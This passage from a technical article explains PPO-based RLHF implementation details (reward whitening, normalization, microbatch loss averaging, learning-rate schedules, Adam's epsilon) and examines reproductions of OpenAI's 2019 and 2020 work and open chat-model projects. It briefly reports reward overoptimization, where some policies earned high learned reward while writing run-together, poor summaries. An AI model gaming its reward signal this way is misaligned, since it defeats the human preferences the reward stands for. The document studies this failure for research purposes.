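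Value clipping slows the correction. The predicted value at the first token of this summary was −4.87, and the clip removes the gradient once a prediction has moved 0.2 toward its target within a batch. Reaching 0.65 would therefore take about 28 batches, although a large step can move the prediction by more than 0.2.

### Whitening and shorter summaries

Whitening a set of values means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In each minibatch, OpenAI's 2019 code whitens both the per-token rewards, which include the KL penalty, and the advantages. It then adds the mean back to the rewards but not to the advantages.

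Setting the function's `shift_mean` option to true removes the mean, although both of Huang and colleagues' accounts describe this setting as shifting the mean back. PyTorch's variance function divides by $n-1$ by default and TensorFlow's by $n$, but the difference is negligible with thousands of tokens.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues trained summarization policies of three sizes against learned reward models, with and without reward whitening. Whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate against human-written ones, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Among summaries of similar length, the two groups of policies performed about equally well, so the lower win rate seems to come mostly from the shorter length. Longer summaries won more often in general, either because GPT-3.5 favors length or because they were better.

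The formula suggests one possible reason for the shorter summaries. Suppose every response has 50 tokens, with a reward of 3 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. The mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation 0.42, so whitening with the mean added back gives

$$0 \;\to\; \frac{0-0.06}{0.42}+0.06 = -0.083, \qquad 3 \;\to\; \frac{3-0.06}{0.42}+0.06 = 7.06$$

Each token before the last now lowers the total reward by 0.083. A response with ten more tokens therefore loses 0.83, equivalent to 0.35 points of the original score. If the average reward were negative, the same formula would favor longer responses. The effect mostly disappears if the program also whitens the padding and keeps the result, because the reduction then applies to the same number of positions in every row. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a developer can check for the effect by logging the value of a zero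 reward after whitening.

Otherwise, whitening the rewards has little direct effect on the policy when the program also whitens the advantages. Once the value model has adjusted, doubling all rewards doubles the advantages, and whitening the advantages cancels the change. The reward scale still affects the value model, because its clip range stays at 0.2 however large the rewards are.

### Minibatch, batch or prompt group

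Whitening over a small set can reverse the sign of an advantage. If one minibatch contains advantages of 1 and 2 and another contains 3 and 4, whitening each separately gives −1 and +1 in both. The update then discourages the response with an advantage of 3 and reinforces the one with an advantage of 2. Whitening all four together gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The 2024 summarization runs avoided this problem by putting all 512 responses in one minibatch.

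Methods without a value model can similarly normalize over either the prompt group or the whole batch. Suppose one prompt's responses score 3.9 and 4.1 and another's score −1 and 1.

| Mean and standard deviation | 3.9 | 4.1 | −1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the group | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Both from the batch | +0.90 | +0.99 | −1.41 | −0.47 |
| Mean from the group, standard deviation from the batch | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.47 | +0.47 |

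Normalizing with group statistics gives a reward gap of 0.2 the same weight as a gap of 2, so it can amplify noise in a learned reward. Normalizing with batch statistics reinforces both responses to the first prompt and discourages both responses to the second, including the better one. The combination in the last row avoids both problems. A programmer who uses it still has to decide whether to compute the batch's standard deviation before or after subtracting the group means. Computing it afterwards would make the advantages in the last row three times as large.

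In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues tested reward normalization on pretrained Qwen3 models with verifiable rewards. After subtracting the group mean, dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's. They attribute this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates.

They also tested leaving out the division by the standard deviation. On easy problems, the responses soon received nearly identical rewards, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it made the updates too large. Training was more stable without the division. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and the two versions performed similarly. In the text, this test uses the batch mean, but the formula averages over only the responses to one prompt, so a reader can't tell which mean to use when reproducing it.

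### Batches and repeated passes

Huang and colleagues illustrate PPO's training loop with a batch of eight items, numbered 0 to 7. The program shuffles the batch, divides it into two minibatches of four, and processes each minibatch as two microbatches of two. The first shuffle produces the order 6, 4, 0, 7, 3, 5, 1, 2.

1. The program computes gradients for items 6 and 4, then for 0 and 7, adds them up, and changes the weights once.
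2. It does the same for items 3 and 5 and for 1 and 2, and changes the weights again.
3. It reshuffles all eight items and repeats the process until it has made four passes.

One batch therefore leads to eight optimizer steps, and each item contributes to four of them. Only the first step uses the same policy that generated the responses.

The 2024 summarization runs used batches of 512 responses, with one minibatch per batch and four passes over each batch. A million responses thus gave about 1,950 batches and 7,800 optimizer steps, and took the runs through the 116,722 training prompts about 8.6 times. Programmers call both a pass over a batch and a pass through the prompts an "epoch", but only a pass through the prompts produces new responses.

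More passes over a batch don't always help. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with verifiable rewards. In pilots with three seeds, reusing samples for several clipped updates per batch, as PPO does, lowered GRPO's accuracy by 5.9 points for the same number of generated tokens. It raised accuracy by 7.7 points for a method that also scored intermediate solution steps by sampling many continuations from them. That method had much more to gain from extra updates because it used 91% of its tokens on the continuations and made only 50 updates, compared with GRPO's 584. Doubling the learning rate also lowered GRPO's accuracy on this model, which suggests that the policy was already changing fast enough.

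OpenAI's 2019 code splits a large batch across eight GPUs instead of using microbatches. Each GPU process samples with a different random seed, but all of them shuffle the dataset with the same seed, which Huang and colleagues suspect is a bug. If the processes also read from the same position, they respond to the same prompts, and the batch has only an eighth as many distinct prompts as it should.

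### Token counts across microbatches

Microbatches should save memory without changing the update. With token averaging, this requires dividing every microbatch's loss by the token count of the whole minibatch. Many programs instead average within each microbatch and then average the results:

$$\text{correct: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{t\in m}\ell_t \qquad\qquad \text{faulty: } \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{t\in m}\ell_t$$

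Here $\ell_t$ is the loss at token $t$, $M$ is the number of microbatches, $N_m$ is the number of tokens in microbatch $m$, and $N$ is the total number of tokens across microbatches. If two microbatches contain 10 and 400 tokens, the faulty version gives each token in the first a weight of $\tfrac12\times\tfrac1{10}=1/20$ and each token in the second a weight of $\tfrac12\times\tfrac1{400}=1/800$. The correct weight for every token is $1/410$.

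Token averaging is implemented incorrectly if the loss is averaged over the tokens in each microbatch and then across microbatches. When each microbatch contains a single response, this is the same as sequence averaging, so a developer who reduces the microbatch size to fit a model into memory can bring back the length bias that token averaging was meant to remove. Splitting the batch doesn't change the result of sequence averaging if every microbatch has the same number of responses.

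The same fault occurs across GPUs when each one divides by its own token count. This causes the slight variation with local batch size that *Gazal-R1* reports. To avoid it, the program has to add up the token counts from all GPUs before computing any gradients. Training software often averages the gradients across GPUs, so the loss may also need multiplying by the number of GPUs. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes its loss with one count of all non-prompt tokens in the batch, which at least makes the intended divisor clear.

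A developer can test for the fault by computing the gradient of one saved minibatch with microbatches of one, two and four responses. The three gradients should match apart from rounding error. The same test also detects code that whitens advantages within microbatches.

### Learning-rate schedules

OpenAI's 2019 code anneals the learning rate to zero, and Huang and colleagues' 2024 runs used a linear schedule for PPO and a cosine schedule for supervised fine-tuning and the reward model, all starting from $3\times10^{-6}$. With a warm-up of $T_w$ steps in a run of $T$ steps, the cosine schedule, as given in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), is

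$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right)$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ and $\eta_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rates. During warm-up, the rate rises linearly from zero. Without warm-up and with a minimum of zero, both schedules are at half the starting rate halfway through. At three quarters, the linear schedule has 25% left and the cosine schedule 15%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a warm-up of 3% to 10% of the steps for fine-tuning.

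The planned length of a run is part of its learning-rate schedule. With linear decay to zero, a run planned for a million responses still has half its initial learning rate after 500,000, while a run planned for 500,000 has reached zero. Checkpoints taken from these two runs after the same amount of training are therefore not equivalent.

There is little controlled evidence on learning-rate schedules in RLHF. Huang and colleagues adopted annealing from OpenAI and didn't test it against a constant rate. The comparisons below all use verifiable rewards.

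The most careful study is by Singh and colleagues, who fixed their hypotheses in advance and used 24 seeds per setting. Doubling a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$ raised accuracy by 1.9 points on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 but lowered it by about three points on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On Qwen2.5, a rate that fell linearly from $2\times10^{-6}$ to zero kept the faster early progress without the drop in accuracy. It came within half a point of a method that chose its training prompts by difficulty. At a constant $10^{-6}$, that method led ordinary GRPO by only 0.8 points across 60 seeds, so the schedule probably gained little over that constant rate.

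Two other studies report that a constant learning rate led to collapse. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved until about step 200, but its reward fell to near zero by step 280. A cosine schedule with a warm-up and a decay to 15% of the peak rate avoided the collapse. The comparison changed both the warm-up and the decay, so it doesn't show which one helped.

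In *Beyond Precision*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed near step 300 at a constant $10^{-6}$. The paper explains why a lower rate can help late in training. For a learning rate $\eta$ and an unbiased gradient estimate, the expected improvement in the objective $J$ from one step is at least

$$\eta\left(1-\frac{K\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla J\|^2 - \frac{K\eta^2}{2}\,\text{Var}$$

where $K$ limits how sharply the objective curves and Var is the noise in the gradient. Halving a small $\eta$ roughly halves the useful first term but divides the noise term by four.

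The proposed schedule uses response length to decide when to lower the learning rate. Average length roughly tripled within a few steps, near step 110 in the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 in an 8-billion-parameter one. The schedule multiplies that step number by 1.8 to set an interval, then halves the rate once per interval until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. For the smaller model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, while 250 only delayed it. For the larger model, 160 worked best. The factor of 1.8 was derived from these two models, so it needs testing elsewhere.

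*Beyond Precision* also found that cutting the training data to a quarter barely changed when training collapsed. A schedule based on passes through the dataset would therefore lower the learning rate at the wrong time whenever the amount of data changed. Decay isn't always necessary, since Singh and colleagues trained with GRPO for 584 updates at a constant rate, although they limited responses to 380 tokens on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 8,192 in *Beyond Precision*.

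### How PyTorch and TensorFlow place Adam's epsilon

The last step is the weight update. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient and a running average $v_t$ of its square, with decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them for being too small at first. PyTorch adds $\varepsilon$ after the correction:

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\varepsilon} = -\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

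where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weight and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The second form multiplies the numerator and denominator by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. TensorFlow's version has the same first factor but adds $\varepsilon$ directly to $\sqrt{v_t}$:

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

With the usual $\beta_2=0.999$, the factor $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ is 0.032 at step $t=1$, so PyTorch's $\varepsilon$ is effectively 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's. The factor rises to 0.31 after 100 steps and 0.80 after 1,000. The table gives the size of the first step as a share of the learning rate, with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ in both libraries.

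| Gradient of the weight | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 99% | 76% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 91% | 24% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 50% | 3% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 9% | 0.3% |

To test two versions of Adam, Huang and colleagues saved the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code. They then trained on the same data in PyTorch with each version and compared the policy after two epochs with the initial policy.

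| | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| Share of clipped ratios | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Replacing only the optimizer brought the PyTorch figures close to OpenAI's, which is strong evidence that the placement of epsilon caused the difference. In complete runs, both versions of Adam performed about equally well with the smallest GPT-2, but with GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's Adam produced larger early spikes in the reward and in the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 in one sentiment run.

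The larger model may have been more sensitive because its individual gradients were smaller and therefore closer to epsilon, but Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) found in pretraining that typical gradients fell to about $10^{-8}$, Adam's default epsilon, at the largest scale and learning rate tested, which made the updates too small.

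Epsilon also makes Adam's steps depend on the loss divisor. Without it, dividing the whole loss by 100 would leave the steps unchanged. With PyTorch's $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the same division reduces a gradient of $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ and the first step from 91% of the learning rate to 9%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes this problem in sparse autoencoders, where averaging over the batch made the gradients very small, and solves it with an epsilon below $10^{-9}$. In RLHF, switching from token averaging to a large constant divisor could therefore slow training even if the responses' relative weights stayed the same.

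A smaller epsilon isn't always better. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that lowering it from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$ in pretraining allowed larger early updates, which sped up learning and steadied the gradients. But pretraining starts from random weights that have to change a great deal, while RLHF starts from a working model, and large early updates can move the policy away from text that the reward model can score reliably.

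## Reproducing OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 results

Many of the details in the preceding sections come from two attempts to reproduce OpenAI's early RLHF work, both led by Shengyi Huang. In 2023, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the program behind the 2019 study and ran OpenAI's original beside it, so they could compare the two number by number. In 2024, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 summarization work. OpenAI had released code to run those trained models but not to train them, so they could compare only the results.

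### What OpenAI found in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the policy continued a passage from a book in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers saw four responses at a time and picked the best.

About 5,000 such choices were enough for each style. Labelers preferred the trained policy to the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons for positive continuations and 86% for descriptive ones. Summarization took 60,000 choices. The table shows how often labelers preferred the trained policy's summary to each alternative.

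| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The policy's summaries beat human-written summaries but lost to the first three sentences of the source text because the policy had learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues called these policies "smart copiers" because they chose what to copy. On Reddit, 28% of summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "so". Copying also kept the summaries accurate, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from the supervised model. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2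 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers had only asked labelers to ensure accuracy, and the labelers preferred copied sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues did not measure how much the human results vary between training runs, because each repetition needs new labels. The variation may be large, since a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 in only 40% of comparisons on Reddit posts. It is therefore hard to say how large a gap between a reproduction's percentages and OpenAI's could arise by chance.

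### What OpenAI found in 2020

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI kept the Reddit task but changed how it gathered data. In 2019, the researchers had agreed with labelers on only about 40% of four-way choices. This time they trained the labelers more closely and collected comparisons in large batches, and they agreed with labelers on 77% of a test set of pairs. The released dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

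OpenAI trained policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger policy's win rate was about 65% after a correction for length, which lowered it by roughly five points. The paper lists only one final policy of each size, so it doesn't show how often the same settings would have failed with another seed.

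### Running the 2019 program again

OpenAI's 2019 code, in the repository *lm-human-preferences*, was hard to run four years later. It uses TensorFlow 1, which does not work on newer A100 GPUs, and it can't split a batch into microbatches. Huang and colleagues could run it only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs, which a single cloud provider rented out at $31 an hour. Part of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so they substituted similar public datasets. The repository's public notes now include a warning that the code may no longer work.

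The replacement book passages were formatted differently, with spaces around punctuation, and Huang and colleagues turned off the step that selects passages starting and ending with a period. They warn that the new data may have changed performance. The comparison between the two programs is still informative, but neither repeated OpenAI's 2019 experiment exactly.

The researchers first compared updates on identical recorded data, which exposed the difference in Adam's epsilon. With a TensorFlow-style optimizer, the new program's approximate KL came within 1% of the original's. The shares of clipped ratios were 0.52% and 0.46%. Across 64 responses of 24 tokens each, those shares would be 8 and 7 of 1,536 tokens, so the gap may come from a single token.

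Next they compared full training runs on the two style tasks and found nearly identical learning curves. These curves show the learned reward, and no labelers judged the new continuations. The sentiment runs also differ from the published experiment in their target KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ to reach 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, while the 2023 reproduction lists 6 for both.

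### Errors in the written account

The code is a safer guide than the post that describes it, because the post gives the KL penalty the wrong sign. In the post's example, which uses the phrase "usually, he would", the formula adds $\beta$ times the rise in log-probability to the reward, whereas Ziegler and colleagues subtract this term. With $\beta = 0.15$, a token whose log-probability has risen by 0.635 would get a bonus of 0.095 instead of a deduction, so code that followed the printed formula would reward the policy for drifting.

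The post also describes the adjustment of $\beta$ as depending on the KL divergence between the current policy and the previous one. In the 2019 paper, the divergence is measured from the original language model $\rho$:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\left(1 + K\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}(\pi_t,\rho)}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right)\right)$$

The paper sets $K$ to 0.1, while the code divides a step count by 10,000. If that count is the number of responses in a batch, a batch of 1,024 gives 0.102, which is close to the paper's value, but a batch of 512 gives 0.051. A developer who copied $K=0.1$ from the paper and halved the batch would adjust $\beta$ about twice as fast per response as the code does.

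### The missing smart copiers

Huang and colleagues did not attempt a full reproduction of summarization. They describe one run that took almost four days and would cost about $3,000 at the quoted price. The reward rose, but the policy seemed to overfit, and they had trouble reproducing the copying behavior. The run apparently used OpenAI's original code, since the rebuilt code did not need such an expensive machine. If so, an error in the rebuilt code can't explain these problems.

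A more likely cause is that OpenAI released only part of its system. OpenAI kept collecting labels while training the policies in the table above, and retrained their reward model 19 times. The public code supports only "offline" training, which fits the reward model once, to labels on the original model's responses. Labelers preferred the policy trained with ongoing label collection to an offline one in 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) Offline policies often wrote inaccurate summaries.

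The public program also works only with the smallest GPT-2, although the released labels come from runs with the larger model. The substituted data and chance are other possible causes. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that much of the advantage of continuous labeling on news articles could be noise. Separating these causes would take several expensive runs, and new human labels if the experiment included continuous collection.

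### Rebuilding the 2020 pipeline

In their 2024 reproduction, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on the comparisons OpenAI released, with four seeds for each size. The main PPO settings matched OpenAI's, including $\beta = 0.05$, four passes over each batch and a million responses, but other parts of the setup differed.

| | OpenAI, 2020 | Reproduction, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
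| Parameters of the policy | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion |
| Initial learning rate for PPO | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ and $7\times10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Responses per PPO batch | 512 and 256 | 512 |
| Choice of reward model | best of 3 to 10 seeds | all four seeds |
| Posts available for PPO | 287,790, about 5% held out | 116,722 |
| Judge of the final summaries | human labelers | GPT-3.5 |

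The reproduction used one learning rate for every training stage and model size. OpenAI tried at least seven rates for supervised fine-tuning and for the reward model, though it chose PPO's rates from "small amounts of experimentation". A result obtained without such a search is more useful to other developers because they can reproduce it without doing a search themselves. But the single rate may not suit every model size, so some of the difference between sizes could come from the learning rate.

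The number of posts differs because Huang and colleagues wrongly assumed that OpenAI had reached a million responses by reusing the supervised dataset's posts about 8.6 times. According to the 2020 paper's appendix, PPO used a larger set that had not been filtered by the length of the human summary. Reaching a million responses would take about 3.7 passes through its training portion. Nobody has tested whether this difference matters. The larger set includes posts with very short or very long summaries, so OpenAI's policy would also have trained on different kinds of posts.

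The fixed score of −1 for summaries without an EOS token is also a guess, based on how the released model's summaries ended. Another rule could have produced the same endings.

### Larger models did better

Every stage of the reproduction improved with model size, as in OpenAI's results. Larger supervised models scored higher on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the human summary. From smallest to largest, the reward models matched labelers' choices on 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of validation comparisons. Accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between seeds.

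OpenAI found that doubling the size of a reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 points. In the reproduction, accuracy rose by 6.1 points from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, or 2.2 points per doubling. The two studies also found similar accuracy on news summaries, which were not used in training. OpenAI's reward models scored 62.4% and 66.5%, and the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models scored 62.7% and 68.6%. The studies may have used different subsets of the news comparisons, so the small differences mean little.

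Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups of comparisons. The smallest reward model scored 50.8% on one batch of labels, about the same as guessing, and 77.1% on another. The validation data compares 241 different pairs of summary sources, while the training data compares only 47. Anyone who reports accuracy on this dataset should therefore use the whole validation set or state which part they used.

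GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. That comparison is more informative than comparing the 80% figure with OpenAI's own win rates, because the same judge assessed the policies and OpenAI's model. Huang and colleagues don't claim that their 1-billion-parameter policy, the closest in size to OpenAI's model, matched its performance.

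### Two failed runs

As the first section describes, two of the 1-billion-parameter runs earned a higher total reward than the others but wrote poor summaries. Their final KL divergences were about 50 and 85. If both belong to the main set of four seeds, half the runs at this size failed. OpenAI's final policies, trained with the same $\beta$, had KL divergences of 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger.

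The gap could arise without a coding error. The KL penalty discourages drift, but the policy still gains if its score rises by more than $\beta \times \text{KL}$. At 85 nats and $\beta = 0.05$, the deduction is 4.25 points. The best validation summaries scored about 6.2 points above the average under the 1-billion-parameter reward models, so a policy that found text scoring that high could gain more than the penalty deducted.

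In OpenAI's earlier experiments with one reward model and one starting policy, lowering the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.07 raised the final KL from 3.8 to 9.4. Lowering it to 0.05 raised the final KL to 19.0, five times its value at 0.10. The penalty's strength relative to the reward also depends on the spread of the reward model's scores, which OpenAI didn't report, so using the same coefficient doesn't guarantee the same constraint.

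OpenAI had seen the same kind of failure when it deliberately weakened the penalty while training against an earlier reward model. Labelers' preference for the outputs first rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. The failed Pythia runs, however, used a setting at which OpenAI's own policies worked. The 2024 paper doesn't explain why some seeds failed and others succeeded.

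### GPT-3.5 as a substitute for labelers

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to judge the accuracy, coverage and coherence of the two summaries in each pair, and randomized their order. The largest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on 77% of the same pairs and the middle one on 73%, but the smallest agreed on less than 40%.

The smallest reward model agreed with human labelers 63% of the time, so it had learned something about their preferences, but it tended to disagree with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 would therefore rate policies trained on the reward model's scores lower than people would, which could exaggerate the gap in quality between the 1-billion-parameter policies and the larger ones. This disagreement can't explain away the two failures, because some of their summaries ran words together without spaces.

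At the other end, the largest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 more often than with labelers (77% against 69%). If the two figures cover similar comparisons, GPT-3.5 may have rated the largest policies more generously than people would. A human evaluation of a few hundred summaries from policies of each size would test both possibilities and need no new training, because the checkpoints are public.

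Length also affects the comparison, because GPT-3.5 preferred longer summaries and PPO made summaries longer. When Huang and colleagues compared policies at equal length, PPO still beat supervised fine-tuning across the range of lengths. OpenAI had found the same with human labelers and estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between its two 6.7-billion-parameter models.

### How closely each result matches

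The two reproductions support claims of different strength, because different checks were possible.

| Check | 2019 style tasks | 2020 summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on identical data | nearly exact after the optimizer change | no original training program to run |
| Learning curves | nearly identical on substitute data | no direct comparison |
| Effect of model size | not part of the match | same direction at every stage |
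| Human preference rates | not measured | not measured |
| Stability across seeds | similar curves | two failures at the smallest size |

The 2019 summarization results belong in neither column, since the only run described did not recover the copying behavior.

The ICLR 2024 blog track version of the 2023 post, by Huang and colleagues, covers implementations in PyTorch and in JAX, another machine-learning framework. Hugging Face's summarization run with TRL, described in the section on response limits, also found a gain from PPO, using a different judge but again no human labelers.

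### A procedure for matching a codebase

The 2023 work suggests checking a rebuilt program in steps, starting with the ones that take the least effort. Each step can detect faults that the previous one can't.

1. **Fix the data.** The developer runs the original program for one batch and saves the prompts, sampled tokens, rewards and starting weights. Both programs should then give the same log-probabilities before any training. The 2023 post supplies a small test. For the prompt "usually" and the response ", he would", the smallest GPT-2 gives the three response tokens log-probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690. A difference beyond rounding points to tokenization, padding, position numbers or temperature.

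2. **Compare the first updates.** Both programs train on the saved batch, and the developer compares the spread of the probability ratios as well as their average. In the 2023 test, the average ratio was 1.005 in the original and 1.011 with PyTorch's Adam, which looks harmless. The variance was seven times as large with PyTorch's Adam.

3. **Compare the learning curves.** Both programs now sample their own responses, with several seeds each. This step tests sampling, data order, the learning-rate schedule and the adjustment of $\beta$. With the paper's settings, $\beta$ can change by at most 2% per batch and needs 35 batches to double, so an error in its adjustment would barely show in the first updates.

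4. **Compare the samples.** The developer reads responses from both programs and measures any behavior that the original work reported. For the 2019 summaries, this could be the share of sentences copied from the post. For the failed Pythia runs, the average number of letters between spaces would have exposed the run-together words, although the total reward looked excellent.

If the curves differ, the developer can save a batch from the point where they separate and repeat the second step there. This also requires the weights and Adam's running averages from that point, because its next update depends on earlier gradients.

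When the original training code is unavailable, as with the 2020 work, a released model can support part of the last step. The developer gives the old and new policies the same posts, samples both at the same temperature, and has the same judges compare the summaries. OpenAI evaluated its policies at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, after finding that this worked better than higher temperatures. A reproduction that sampled at 0.7 for its final evaluation could therefore fall short of OpenAI's results even if its training matched exactly.

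## Reproducing PPO-based chat models, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's InstructGPT and a similar assistant from Anthropic, both described in 2022, made PPO the usual way to train a chat model on human preferences. Over the next two years, several open projects tried to build such models from public data. Except where noted, these projects trained against learned reward models.

### Why chat models were harder to reproduce than summaries

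OpenAI released the comparisons behind its summarization work but not those behind InstructGPT. Anthropic released comparisons, which two of the projects below used. Neither company released its assistant's weights or training code.

Evaluation was also harder, because a request for advice has many good answers, whereas a Reddit summary can be judged against a human-written one. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a single labeler agreed with the majority of three others on only 66% of response pairs. Each human evaluation of one model in the study cost $242.

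Chat responses run to hundreds of tokens, which the policy has to generate one at a time. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) estimates that generating 256-token responses accounts for about 20% of the computation in the PPO stage but can take most of the time.

PPO uses four models at once: the policy and value models, which are trained, and the reward and reference models, which are frozen. With Adam in mixed precision, a trained model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter and a frozen one takes 2. Four models of 7 billion parameters would need about 250 gigabytes before generating any text. Four models of one billion parameters, the smallest size in the summarization reproduction, would need about 36 gigabytes.

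### trlX and its two sets of settings

Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) presented trlX, a library for RLHF, and used it to train models with 160 million to 20 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness data. They scored every policy's responses with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that matched labelers' choices on 72% of test pairs.

To save memory, the policy, value model and reference model share the frozen lower layers of one network. The runs trained only the top eight layers, which is two thirds of the layers in the smallest model but less than a fifth of those in the largest. In tests on a simpler sentiment task, models reached their highest reward with about half their layers frozen.

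Havrilla and colleagues found that large batches were critical for reliable gradients. The policy overfitted to the reward model when training ran too long or the KL penalty was too weak, so they stopped runs early. The runs have two descriptions, and a developer who wants to repeat them has to choose one.

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | 0.005, held constant | 0.01, with a target KL of 6 |
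| Responses per batch | 128 | 256 |
| Eight layers | trained | listed as frozen |
| Effect of scaling rewards | significant improvement | small boost |

Batch size particularly affects overfitting. The runs lasted 9,000 steps on 200,000 prompts, which is almost six passes with 128 responses per batch and almost twelve with 256.

Labelers preferred the PPO policy to a supervised model of the same size in at least 60% of comparisons, at every size. Havrilla and colleagues also repeated OpenAI's summarization task and describe their win rates as comparable to the originals. But their rate of over 70% for the larger models is measured against supervised models, while the OpenAI figure they show beside it is measured against human-written summaries, so the similarity is weak evidence that the reproduction matched.

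They also tested the models on public benchmarks, where InstructGPT had lost accuracy. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, from 56% to 40%, and PPO then left it at 41%. Applying PPO directly to the pretrained model raised accuracy to 61%. In these runs, the drop in accuracy came from supervised fine-tuning, and it was larger when the training loss covered whole dialogues instead of only the assistant's responses.

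### DeepSpeed-Chat

DeepSpeed-Chat, from Microsoft, runs all three InstructGPT stages with one script. It includes two details that other open projects often left out. One is mixing next-word prediction on pretraining text into the PPO updates. The other is an exponential moving average of the weights, which the program updates after each step:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

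With $\alpha = 0.99$, the average of the weights mostly reflects the last few hundred steps, so it smooths out fluctuations between updates. Yao and colleagues cite InstructGPT's finding that the averaged weights usually give better responses than the final ones.

DeepSpeed-Chat measures training speed. Its full pipeline trained a 13-billion-parameter OPT model in 13.6 hours on eight GPUs. Its evidence of quality is a sample conversation, and it does not compare the PPO policy with the supervised model it started from. The reward model had only 350 million parameters. In the Pythia summarization work, a reward model about three times that size agreed with labelers on 63% of comparisons, so the reward could well have been a weak point.

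In the GitHub issue *messy response from model trained with opt-1.3b and Dahoas/rm-static*, a user reported very poor conversations after running the default pipeline with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The user knew that the developers called it a toy model and asked whether such results were normal. The report doesn't show how much of the problem came from PPO and how much from the model's small size. Checking this would require running the same prompts through the supervised checkpoint.

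### AlpacaFarm and the run that humans did not prefer

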